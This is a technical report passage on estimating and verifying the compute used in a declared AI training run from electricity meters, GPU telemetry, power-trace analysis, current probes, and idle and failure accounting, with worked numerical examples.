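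Many GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. The auditor can find how much energy a GPU used during a job by subtracting the total at the start from the total at the end. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this counter to power readings because the readings are too slow to capture brief changes. Fischetti found that data-center GPUs have the counter but some workstation models don't.

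A more accurate meter on a sample of nodes would show whether the GPU sensors share an error. The nodes' built-in sensors are less suitable because such sensors were off by about 5% in comparisons that Pasianotto and colleagues cite. Results for NVIDIA chips don't carry over to other makers' chips. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) examines AMD's sensors.

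### Comparing the records with the submeter

After calculating the energy of every job, the auditor adds the energy of idle GPUs, storage and network equipment and compares the total with the suite's submeter reading. This reconciliation test is like the one that compares all the tenants' energy with the building's. The submeter doesn't depend on the scheduler, so the comparison can reveal energy that the scheduler's records leave out.

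Suppose the submeter reads 40 GWh and the records account for 39.2 GWh. The other 0.8 GWh might have gone to wiring losses or to a job missing from the log. At 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh, it could have powered 1.36 × 10^24 FLOP. Until the auditor can explain it, they must add this amount to the declared run's upper bound, which rises from 3.05 to 3.19 × 10^25 FLOP. The lower bound stays the same, because nothing shows that the run used the unexplained energy.

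The calculation must also include the submeter's own error. If the submeter could read 1% low, the suite might have used another 0.4 GWh. The unexplained energy could then be as much as 1.2 GWh, enough for 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Comparing the figures hour by hour, as well as over the full 90 days, helps explain a gap. If the missing 0.8 GWh is spread evenly, it is a constant draw of 0.37 MW, which could be a power-conversion loss or a few racks without monitoring. If it all falls within four days, the draw averages 8.3 MW, about as much as the entire declared run, and the auditor should look for a missing job. Hourly comparisons also prevent an excess in one week from canceling out a gap in another.

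If the records add up to more than the submeter reading, the auditor should look for jobs counted twice or sensors that read high. These errors are easy to overlook when the records also omit some energy. For example, if the records include 1 GWh of research jobs twice and omit 1 GWh of training, they still add up to 40 GWh.

Energy recorded as storage use needs its own evidence. In Trieste, 23 storage servers drew about 9.2 kW when idle and about 5% more during a heavy test. Storage should therefore appear as a nearly constant load. If the power attributed to storage at the worked site rose and fell by megawatts, the auditor would have good reason to inspect the equipment.

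### Checking job labels

The submeter can't show whether a job's label is correct. If a developer labels 5 GWh of the declared run as inference, the suite's total is still 40 GWh. Labels may also be wrong by accident. At VISPA, users choose the project label for each job, and the system groups unlabeled jobs together.

One way to check a label is to look for other records the work should have produced. An inference service normally records how many requests it answered and how much text it generated, as the one in Trieste does. A node that supposedly spent a month on inference but has no matching requests needs an explanation.

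The GPUs' own readings can also help separate training from other jobs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier for this purpose. Once a second, it uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. It doesn't need access to the model or its data, which makes it easier for a developer to accept. In tests on 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, it was right 98.2% of the time.

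It also mistook about 3% of other work for training, so an auditor who checked 1,000 genuine inference jobs would flag roughly 31 of them. A flag is therefore a reason to ask for the request records, but it doesn't prove that the label is false.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested training jobs that had been disguised as other work. They left one type of disguise at a time out of the classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on it. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. At 43%, the classifier missed more than half of the training it was supposed to find. The tests used at most eight GPUs at a time, so they don't show how well the method works on a run with thousands.

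Even a classifier that perfectly identified training jobs would not fully settle how to divide the energy, because many research jobs are training jobs too. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a program that learned only from the power readings of Llama models in training and recognized the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, as similar. This helps distinguish language-model training from inference, but it suggests that power readings may not show which of two similar models a job was training.

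To separate research jobs from the declared run, the auditor has to examine the code, the training logs and the saved copies of the model. If the auditor can't do this, the 8 GWh of research jobs might also belong to the run, which could then have used up to 26 GWh and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the inference labels are also unreliable, those upper bounds rise to 36 GWh and 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Records the auditor has to trust

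The scheduler log and the GPU readings come from computers that the developer controls. The auditor can test most of these records against something else, but each test leaves a gap:

| Record | What it is used for | How the auditor can test it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job log | Finding the nodes that worked on the run | Power on those nodes' circuits should change at the logged times | What the jobs were computing |
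| List of nodes and circuits | Matching each node to a meter | Inspect the racks, or switch off a node and watch the meter | That nobody moved equipment before the inspection |
| GPU power readings | Dividing a node's energy among its jobs | Compare their sum with a meter on the node or rack | The split between GPUs in the same node |
| GPU activity readings | Checking whether a job was training | Compare them with changes in the node's power | Most readings other than power |
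| Job labels | Deciding which jobs belong to the run | Request records, code and saved models | That the developer has handed over complete and genuine files |

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that current GPUs have no tamper-evident usage log and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. This also limits the classifier's results, because Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can alter the readings. They say that chips would need additional protection to guarantee this when the operator owns the hardware.

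Auditors could rely less on these counters by installing their own sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this approach, using separate equipment to measure the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200. Auditors would have to install the sensors before the run began.

For a run that has already finished, an auditor who trusts none of the developer's records has only the landlord's submeter readings. All 40 GWh could then have gone to the declared run, which gives an upper bound of 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the bound from accurate job records. Any tighter estimate would have to come from how the suite's power changed over time.

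## Splitting a power trace when job records are missing

A power trace, the record of a meter's readings over time, contains more information than a 90-day total. If a suite's power jumps by several megawatts on the day training began, the size of the jump gives some idea of the run's size. Disaggregation means splitting such a trace into estimates for the separate loads that produced it:

P(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + noise

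P(t) is the metered power at time t, each p is the power of one load, and the noise is the meter's error. The auditor knows only P(t). At any moment, countless combinations of loads could add up to the same reading, so the auditor has to tell the loads apart by when their power changes or by the pattern it follows.

### Why many splits fit the same trace

Suppose a meter records training and inference together, and the two always rise and fall in the same proportion:

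| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered total (MW) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Possible split: training + inference | 4 + 6 | 8 + 12 | 4 + 6 |
| Another possible split | 8 + 2 | 16 + 4 | 8 + 2 |

A power trace cannot separate training from inference if both loads follow the same pattern over time. If training draws a × s(t) and inference draws b × s(t), where s(t) is the shared pattern, the total is (a + b) × s(t). Many pairs of a and b with the same sum fit every reading, so a longer trace or a better meter would not help.

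Constant loads have the same problem. If training used 5 MW more throughout and storage used 5 MW less, the trace would look identical. The auditor can rule out splits in which a load is negative or exceeds the capacity of its equipment, but the remaining range may be wide.

Training can look constant on an hourly power trace. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares it at that resolution to a large, fairly steady industrial load, whereas inference varies randomly with demand. A training run therefore stands out mainly when it starts or stops or, on a much faster meter, as power swings with each training iteration.

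### Measuring the step when a run starts and ends

The simplest method compares power before, during and after the run. Suppose a submeter on another developer's suite records an average of 12 MW of IT power in the two weeks before a run, 30 MW during it and 12.5 MW in the two weeks after. The auditor assumes that without the run, the suite would have drawn the average of the before and after figures:

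added power = 30 − (12 + 12.5) ÷ 2 = 17.75 MW

Over 2,000 hours, this comes to 35.5 GWh. With the usual conversion factor, 35.5 GWh corresponds to between 3.6 and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The main uncertainty is how much power the other loads drew during the run. Suppose inference power varies by 1.5 MW. If the variations are independent from hour to hour, they almost cancel out, and the error in the run's energy is about 0.13 GWh. But if inference power stayed 1.5 MW above or below its assumed level for the whole run, the error is 1.5 × 2,000 hours, or 3.0 GWh. This could happen if the developer moved users to another site to free up GPUs. The run's energy could then be anywhere from 32.5 to 38.5 GWh, which widens the compute range to 3.3–6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

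The step also excludes the power that the run's GPUs were already drawing while idle. By the Brookhaven figures, a GPU's share of node power rises from 0.23 kW when idle to 1.05 kW, so each GPU adds 0.82 kW to the trace. A step of 17.75 MW would then mean about 21,600 GPUs, which were drawing 5 MW before the run. Including that power raises the run's energy to 45.5 GWh and the upper bound on its compute to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

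This correction depends on measuring idle power for the whole node. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPUs and processors in nodes with four H100s drew about 420 W when idle, or 12% of their combined rating. Those figures leave out the rest of the node. If an auditor assumed that idle power was 12% of training power, instead of the 22% implied by the Brookhaven figures, the corrected energy would be only 40.3 GWh.

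The GPUs may also have been busy beforehand. If research jobs stopped to make room for the run, the step in power shows only how much more the run drew than those jobs did. An auditor with no evidence of what the machines were doing has to allow that the run used all 60 GWh the suite consumed during that period, which gives an upper bound of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Interruptions can improve the estimate of a run's power. When a run crashes and restarts an hour later, other loads have had little time to change, so the drop and recovery give a cleaner measurement than readings taken weeks apart. Several drops of similar size are better evidence than one. The GPUs usually stay switched on during a crash, so the auditor still has to add their idle power to the measured drop.

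Some drops in power aren't caused by jobs starting or stopping. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. When power equipment nears its limit, the operator lowers the power limit of every GPU that equipment supplies. An auditor could mistake the resulting drop for part of a run ending. The choice of sensor also matters, because readings from Meta's rack power supplies consistently overstate consumption. The company corrects them using sensors on the panels that feed groups of racks.

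### Fitting known load patterns

If the auditor knows roughly how each load behaves, regression can estimate how much of each pattern the trace contains. Suppose the developer can't produce its job log but does have a count of users' requests, and the auditor knows when the run was active. Four readings from the suite might look like this:

| Requests per second (thousands) | Run active? | Suite power (MW) |
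|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 10 |
| 4 | No | 12 |
| 2 | Yes | 18 |
| 4 | Yes | 20 |

The auditor fits the equation:

power = constant + a × requests + b × run

where "run" is 1 when the run is active and 0 otherwise. An extra two thousand requests per second add 2 MW whether or not the run is active, so a is 1 MW per thousand. The run adds 8 MW at either level of traffic, so b is 8 MW. The other 8 MW is constant, and the regression can't show what used it.

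With only the first and last rows, the auditor would see power rise by 10 MW as the run started and traffic doubled. The run could have added 8 MW and the extra traffic 2 MW, or the other way around.

Real loads usually overlap less completely. For two patterns, the error in each estimate grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between them:

| Correlation between the two patterns | Error compared with unrelated patterns |
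|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.3 times |
| 0.99 | 7.1 times |
| 1 | No unique answer |

The equation also assumes that power rises linearly with the number of requests. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a node answering prompts with Llama-3 70B reached about 2.8 kW at 25 prompts per second and then leveled off. An auditor who fitted the line to quiet hours would overestimate inference power at busy times and therefore underestimate the training run's power.

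#### WattScope

A trained model can learn more complicated patterns. WattScope, the server-power system by Guan and colleagues, adapts a technique that uses a home's electricity meter to identify which appliances are running. An electric dryer is easy to identify because it uses so much power, and a refrigerator because it switches on and off regularly. Small electronics with irregular use are much harder. Guan and colleagues found regular patterns in computing too, with strongly repeating power use in more than half of 10,000 jobs sampled from Microsoft's cloud.

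WattScope uses a neural network that takes a server's last 100 power readings and estimates how much of the current power belongs to one job. With readings every five minutes, it uses about eight hours of history. Guan and colleagues tested it in several ways:

| Test | Average error |
|---|---|
| Five jobs sharing one server | 22.4% |
| One job on each of 1,100 servers, with about 40 other jobs per server | About 9% |
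| Jobs replayed on physical servers for three weeks | 7.1% |

The error is the average gap between a job's estimated and true power at each moment, divided by the job's average power. It was often below 10% and tended to be higher for jobs whose power varied a lot.

For the first two tests, Guan and colleagues had to calculate the "true" power because nobody can attach a meter to a single program. They took five-minute averages of processor and memory use from cloud companies' records and converted them to watts using measurements from a test server. The results therefore show how well WattScope separates these calculated loads, but they don't include any error in the conversion. For the replay, the researchers ran each job alone to measure its power.

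The percentages measure error at individual moments, so they can't be applied directly to a training run's total energy. Over 90 days, those errors may cancel, or the model may be consistently too high or too low. In the five-job test, guessing each job's average power at every moment gave an error of 32.5%, not far above WattScope's 22.4%, but that guess requires knowing the average, which is what an auditor wants to find out.

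WattScope also needs the scheduler to supply the number and type of jobs on each server, and most tests used a model trained on the same job's earlier power use. An auditor without job records would have neither the job information nor the trained model. The tests covered ordinary processors but no GPUs or whole data centers. WattScope can detect a poorly fitting model by comparing the sum of its estimates with the meter reading, but this check misses energy assigned to the wrong job.

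#### Models of a whole facility

Facility models combine measurements of individual jobs to predict a site's total power, the reverse of splitting a shared trace. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power of H100 jobs, including language-model fine-tuning, image-model training and inference, every tenth of a second. They then simulated a year at a colocation site with 10 MW of IT equipment, using job patterns from an AI laboratory in Shanghai and calculating power in one-minute steps.

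The simulated site never drew more than about 7.3 MW, even when every node was busy, because no job kept its nodes near their rated power. With an average of 20% of nodes in use, the site drew 2.4 MW, of which idle nodes used about 1 MW. With 80% in use, it drew 5.9 MW.

An auditor could use such a model to test an operator's account. If the operator of a similar site said that only 20% of nodes had been busy but the meter averaged 5.9 MW, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. A match would be weaker evidence for the account than a mismatch would be against it, because many combinations of jobs can produce the same total power.

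The model's accuracy is also limited by the jobs that were measured. Power patterns varied widely between AI models. Image-model training on 16 nodes swung between about 12 and 48 kW. In a separate simulation of an inference site, demand rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., but this daily pattern faded when the servers were nearly full. An auditor would therefore have the most trouble using it to identify inference at a busy site.

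Some studies have no measured traces. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) generated its daily profiles with a planning tool. The inference profile varied more than the training profile but still averaged 92% of its peak. If real inference is that steady, hourly readings do little to distinguish it from training.

### Following the training cadence

Training has a more distinctive pattern at shorter intervals. In each iteration, the GPUs compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. They do this in step, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls about once a second. This repetition rate is the run's cadence. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. For 50,000 H100s rated at 700 W each, total power could swing by up to 28 MW.

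*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the cadence in a facility's power trace. The cadence is hard to find because it drifts. Every iteration waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency then loses the signal.

Their detector follows the cadence as it moves:

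1. It divides a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second and compares each with the frame's median.
3. It finds the path through the frames that best combines strong swings with small changes in frequency. Each step to a neighboring frequency lowers the score, so a path can't simply jump to the strongest signal in every frame.
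4. It reports training if the path's average score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set this so that 1% of simulated traces with inference in place of the main run would cause a false alarm.

The new detector found at least 96% of simulated runs, even when the cadence drifted widely. A fixed-frequency test found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift, all of which the new detector found.

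The meter has to be fast enough to capture the swing:

| Meter setting | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings per second, no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 1 reading per second, no averaging | 33% |
| 20 readings per second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings per second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

Averaging over one second removes a one-second cycle because each reading includes a complete rise and fall. The minimum of two readings per second applies only to meters without an anti-alias filter, which removes changes too fast for the meter to record correctly. Without this filter, a cadence that is too fast appears at a false, lower frequency, where the detector can still find it. A meter with a sharp filter needs about 3.4 readings per second.

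Even the once-a-second readings in Trieste would miss much of the signal. The auditor can use this method on a finished run only if someone kept unusually detailed readings.

#### Detection without an energy measurement

The detector can show that a trace contains a training-like rhythm, but it doesn't measure the run's energy because it compares the swing with other activity in the same frame. If every load doubled, the score would stay the same.

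Measuring the swing in megawatts wouldn't solve this either, because the auditor doesn't know how far the run's power falls during communication. A 3 MW swing could come from a run that peaks at 10 MW and drops by 30%, or from one that peaks at 3.75 MW and drops by 80%. Kimpson and colleagues say that finding a run's size requires knowing its total energy. Even total energy may leave a wide range of possible compute, a problem that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses.

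If a trace contains several steps of similar size, the auditor can supplement the step method by checking which steps coincide with the start or end of a training cadence. A single five-minute detection of that cadence is not enough to establish that a training run took place. A 90-day trace contains 25,920 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 260 detections at a site with no large training run.

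#### False alarms and simulated data

Other equipment and jobs can have a similar rhythm. On a single A100 GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that the chip's power controller made its power draw swing at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second when the load varied. Power draw during inference can also repeat regularly, especially when processing large batches of text offline. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for signals from their own instruments.

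Smaller training jobs can also be mistaken for the declared run. In the simulations, large runs had cadences of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second and fine-tuning jobs had cadences of 0.3 to 0.7. An auditor who found a cadence of 0.6 could not tell from the frequency alone whether it came from the declared run or a fine-tuning job.

All of the detection rates come from simulated data. The training traces use a model that Ko and Zhu built to study AI's effects on power grids in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They based it on published measurements but couldn't test it against a full data center, because companies keep those readings private. Kimpson and colleagues had to design their own inference model and haven't checked it against real traces. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the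 lack of real data and uses three shapes for the training cycle: brief dips, bursts of computation and a square wave.

The simulated run accounted for 90% of the AI load's peak power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. The 96% detection rate may not apply to the worked site, where the declared run used 45% of the suite's energy and shared the suite's meter with a large inference service. An operator who wants to hide a run can also lower the chance of detection, though Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective methods made training less efficient.

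### Probes on individual GPUs

A probe on a GPU's power cable can record much faster changes than a facility meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around an H200's power cable and took 10 million readings per second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

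The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, when the GPU adjusts the model's parameters at the end of an iteration. This step doesn't occur in inference, and it leaves a quieter signal than the rest of training because memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does. The useful information was mostly at frequencies below 20 kHz, and keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed accuracy.

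Like the telemetry classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested, the probe identifies the type of work. But the auditor owns the probe, so the operator's software can't alter its readings. The probe doesn't measure energy either, because this kind of sensor responds only to changes in current. A GPU drawing a steady 300 W would produce the same signal as one drawing a steady 600 W.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses a similar probe, but its detector learns only the signals of the work the operator has declared, such as inference and idling, and flags anything else. It therefore sees no examples of training beforehand. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

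This approach needs recordings of every kind of declared work. A detector fitted only to recordings of text generation signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. An incomplete set of recordings can also make the detector miss training without raising any false alarms, depending on which recordings the auditor uses to set the alarm threshold. Auditors can test for this by running a known training job and checking whether the detector flags it.

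If each probe raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, probes on all 20,000 GPUs in the worked site's suite would raise more than 2,000 an hour. Probing a sample of GPUs would be more manageable and could help check whether nodes labeled as inference were doing inference. The auditor would still need ordinary meters to measure the nodes' energy.

### Power smoothing for the grid

Operators have reasons to remove the cadence that have nothing to do with audits. Large, regular swings can disturb the electricity grid, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to grid-connection rules that limit their size. The main methods affect an auditor's readings in different ways:

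| Method | Effect on the cadence | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries or capacitors | Reduce the swing at meters upstream | Little change apart from storage losses |
| Extra GPU activity during pauses | Reduces the swing at the GPU itself | Adds energy that performs no training |
| Starting several runs a few seconds apart | Swings partly cancel in the combined trace | Almost none |

EasyRider, for example, puts storage equipment in each rack that spreads millisecond-long changes in power over 30 seconds or more. A meter outside the rack would show little of a one-second cadence, but it would still show clear steps when a run starts and ends. The auditor could recover the cadence by placing a meter between the storage and the GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues note that a meter on the storage equipment would also work if the storage charges and discharges with each iteration.

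Moving the meter wouldn't help if software keeps the GPUs busy between training steps. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that NVIDIA offers a related "power burner" mode, which keeps power from falling too quickly when a job ends. This mode could make the end of a run harder to identify and add energy use after training has stopped.

Power smoothing, which uses extra energy to fill dips in a run's power draw, could noticeably change a compute estimate. In Ko and Zhu's model, power drops by about 30% for 20% to 45% of each iteration. Filling those dips completely would increase the run's energy by 6% to 16%, so a run that would have used 18 GWh would use 19.1 to 20.8 GWh for the same training. The auditor should ask whether smoothing was on and use a node-power figure measured under the same conditions.

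Starting runs at different times is less disruptive, since a delay of a few seconds hardly matters to a job that lasts for hours. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes choosing start times so that one run's peaks coincide with another's dips. Two large runs could then look like one nearly steady load in the combined trace, although separate meters on each run's racks would still show both.

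*From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes software smoothing as a useful first layer that is too slow for some electrical disturbances, so operators may combine it with storage. An auditor who finds no cadence in the power trace should ask about smoothing and storage before concluding that no training took place.

### Applying the methods to the worked site

Suppose the worked site's landlord kept hourly power readings for the suite before, during and after the 90 days, and the declared run's 7,900 GPUs were idle before and after. Starting the run would raise the suite's power by about 6.5 MW, or 14.1 GWh over 90 days. If the other loads could have changed by 1 MW for the whole run, that estimate could be off by 2.2 GWh.

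Adding the GPUs' idle power brings the estimate to 18 GWh, with a range of 15.2 to 20.8 GWh. This corresponds to 1.5 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a much narrower range than the suite's total allows. But the estimate depends on the GPUs having been idle beforehand, which an hourly trace can't confirm.

The lower bound needs fewer assumptions. Whatever the GPUs were doing before, the run must have used at least the energy it added, which is 11.9 GWh after subtracting the error. At 30% utilization, that energy corresponds to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. The auditor still needs evidence that the step in power came from the declared run. A fast meter could help by showing that a training cadence began at the same time.

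The upper bound is harder to reduce. The suite's other 22 GWh might include more of the same run, perhaps on GPUs that were already training before the step. Until the auditor has evidence of what used that energy, the upper bound stays at 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure for the suite's full 40 GWh.

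## Accounting for idle time, failed jobs and preliminary runs

A GPU can draw power without doing any arithmetic, and it can do arithmetic that the finished model never uses. An auditor who knows exactly how much energy went to the declared run still has to allow for both. Five kinds of energy need separate treatment:

| Kind of energy | Did the chips perform training operations? | Did those operations shape the final model? |
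|---|---|---|
| Unallocated idle GPUs and spares | No | – |
| Execution-idle GPUs, which hold a loaded program but do almost nothing | Almost none | – |
| Hangs and restarts | Very few | – |
| Work computed and then lost after a failure | Yes | No, because the run went back to an earlier saved copy |
| Preliminary and abandoned runs | Yes | Only if the final model reused their parameters or data, or through what the developers learned |

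### Idle GPUs and spares

A GPU with no program loaded is in deep idle and draws only its baseline power. The unallocated GPUs at the site in the worked example used 2 GWh in this state.

Spares are easier to overlook because they can be part of the run's own allocation. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), Meta can reserve a few standby GPUs to replace failed ones, because returning all the GPUs to the company's cloud and requesting a new set can take up to five minutes. Google likewise kept a small number of chip groups in each large cluster as standbys when it trained Gemini Ultra, according to *Gemini*. If 2% of the declared run's 7,900 GPUs had been idle spares for all 90 days, they would have used about 0.08 GWh, or less than 0.5% of the run's energy.

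Faulty machines can also drop out of a run temporarily. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 224 multi-node training sessions over 73 days on a 63-node cluster, where three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The auditor should therefore check each session's node list instead of assuming that the same machines trained throughout.

### GPUs with a loaded program but little activity

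A GPU can also become almost inactive in the middle of a job, for example while it waits for data. In this execution-idle state, it still draws well above its baseline power. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* reports that an L40S GPU drew about 110 W while execution-idle during one job and about 35 W after the program ended. The researchers suspect that GPUs keep their clocks running fast so that they can resume work quickly. In a controlled test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes of inactivity.

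The study counts a GPU as execution-idle when a program is loaded, every available measure of compute and memory activity is below 5%, and data transfer is below 1 GB/s. These conditions must last at least five seconds, which excludes the brief communication pauses in a training iteration that lasts about a second.

The researchers recorded 756 GPUs in a university cluster once a second for 31 days in February and March 2026. The GPUs used 74,491 kWh, and users' jobs accounted for 93% of it. For jobs lasting at least two hours, the table shows how much of the time and energy went to execution-idle once a program was on the GPU:

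| Type of job | Share of time | Share of GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | Just under 20% | 10.7% |
| Training | 13% | 6% |
| Batch inference | 12% | 7% |
| Long-lived services answering live requests | 61% | 48% |

These shares leave out time when a job had reserved a GPU but not yet loaded a program onto it, perhaps because it was still downloading a model. GPUs spent 24% of all reserved time in deep idle, but used only 7% of the energy during that time. Computation can therefore begin well after the start time in the scheduler log.

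The result also depends on the five-second minimum. Execution-idle time accounted for 13.9% of energy across all jobs with a one-second minimum and 8% with a ten-second minimum.

The 6% for training may not apply to a frontier run, where the share could be higher or lower. More than half of the cluster's GPUs were L40 or L40S models, and only 24 were H100s. The L40S lacks NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Almost half of the execution-idle periods followed heavy traffic on PCIe, the slower link between a GPU and the rest of its server. University users also run a wide mix of jobs, which the researchers sorted into types by keywords in the job records. Engineers on a frontier run work harder to keep the GPUs busy, but one late machine can leave thousands of others idle.

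Waiting appears to be common in large runs too. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance, each using at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how long each job would have taken if no GPU had lagged behind the others. Lagging GPUs had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and in the worst cases they wasted 45% of the job's resources. The delays came more often from software dividing the work unevenly or pausing to clear memory, and rarely from broken hardware. Larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones.

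At the worked site, 6% of the declared run's energy would be about 1.1 GWh. Whether the auditor should subtract it depends on how the developer measured utilization. An average over the whole run already includes the pauses, so subtracting their energy would count the same loss twice. If the developer measured utilization only during normal training steps, removing the 1.1 GWh is reasonable and lowers the upper bound from 3.05 to about 2.87 × 10^25 FLOP. But an auditor who needs a safe upper bound should subtract only idle energy measured in the run itself.

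### Hangs, restarts and lost work

When a machine fails in the middle of a large run, the other GPUs usually stop and wait while the software detects the failure, replaces the machine, reconnects the GPUs and loads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The run then repeats the work lost since that checkpoint.

A hang can last as long as the restart that follows it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that many kinds of failure would go unnoticed until a default timeout of about ten minutes. ByteDance found them in 2 to 60 seconds with regular inspections.

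Meta published unusually detailed failure data for its Llama 3 405B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. (Meta's breakdown of causes contains an error. It gives the 148 failures from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the unexpected total, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The counts do add up to 419.)

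Meta didn't report how much time each interruption cost. Suppose each of the 419 unexpected ones destroyed 10 minutes of computed work and caused 8 minutes of hanging and restarting. The 54 days contain 1,296 hours:

| Loss | Minutes per interruption | Total hours | Share of 1,296 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed work that the run had to repeat | 10 | 69.8 | 5.4% |
| Hang and restart | 8 | 55.9 | 4.3% |
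| **Total** | **18** | **125.7** | **9.7%** |

The chips performed training operations during the first 5.4% but not during the other 4.3%. The assumed 18 minutes is close to the maximum that Meta's figures allow. If useful training excludes work that the run later lost, losses of all kinds took less than 129.6 hours, or at most 18.6 minutes per unexpected interruption.

Losing 10 minutes of work per failure implies a checkpoint every 20 minutes, because a failure falls on average halfway between two checkpoints. With hourly checkpoints, each failure would destroy 30 minutes of work, and the total loss would rise to 20.5% of the time, including 16.2% from lost work alone. If useful training excludes lost work, Meta's figures allow only 10% for all losses, so Meta must have saved checkpoints more than once an hour.

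These are shares of time, and the shares of energy differ because GPUs draw less power during a restart. If the GPUs fell to the idle power measured at Brookhaven, restarts would use about 1% of the run's energy and lost work about 5.6%. The real figure for restarts is probably higher, since GPUs with a loaded program don't usually drop to idle power. In the declared run, lost work used a larger share of the energy than in this example, 1.8 of 18 GWh.

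A power trace can show how long the restarts took, but not how much work the run lost, because repeated steps look the same as new ones. To measure the lost work, the auditor needs the training log and the checkpoint records. If the log reaches step 10,430 and then resumes from step 10,400, the run lost 30 steps. At 20 seconds per step, the average Salpekar and colleagues report for their largest runs, that is 10 minutes of work.

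### Failure rates at larger scale

Failures matter much more for large jobs than for small ones. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters over 11 months. On the larger cluster, hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time. Checkpoints preserved most of the work done in that time. The average time between failures was 47.7 days for jobs with 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs with 1,024 GPUs.

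Kokolis and colleagues also give a formula for the share of time a long run spends making progress, assuming that it doesn't have to queue for machines:

productive share ≈ [1 − failure rate × (restart time + half the checkpoint interval)] ÷ [1 + time to save a checkpoint ÷ checkpoint interval]

For the Llama example, the numerator is 1 − 0.097, or 90.3%. If training paused for one minute to save each checkpoint, the denominator would be 1.05 and the productive share would fall to 86%. Frequent checkpoints therefore reduce lost work but add pauses. Kokolis and colleagues had no reliable way to track restart and checkpoint times across their clusters, so they used typical values from research teams.

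Newer runs have lost less time. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% effective training time and 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. Llama 3's interruption rate was about 3.8 on the same measure, assuming eight GPUs per server.

They forecast much worse for 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. They propose dividing the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so the others can continue when one fails. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, and they calculate that it would raise effective training time to 80%.

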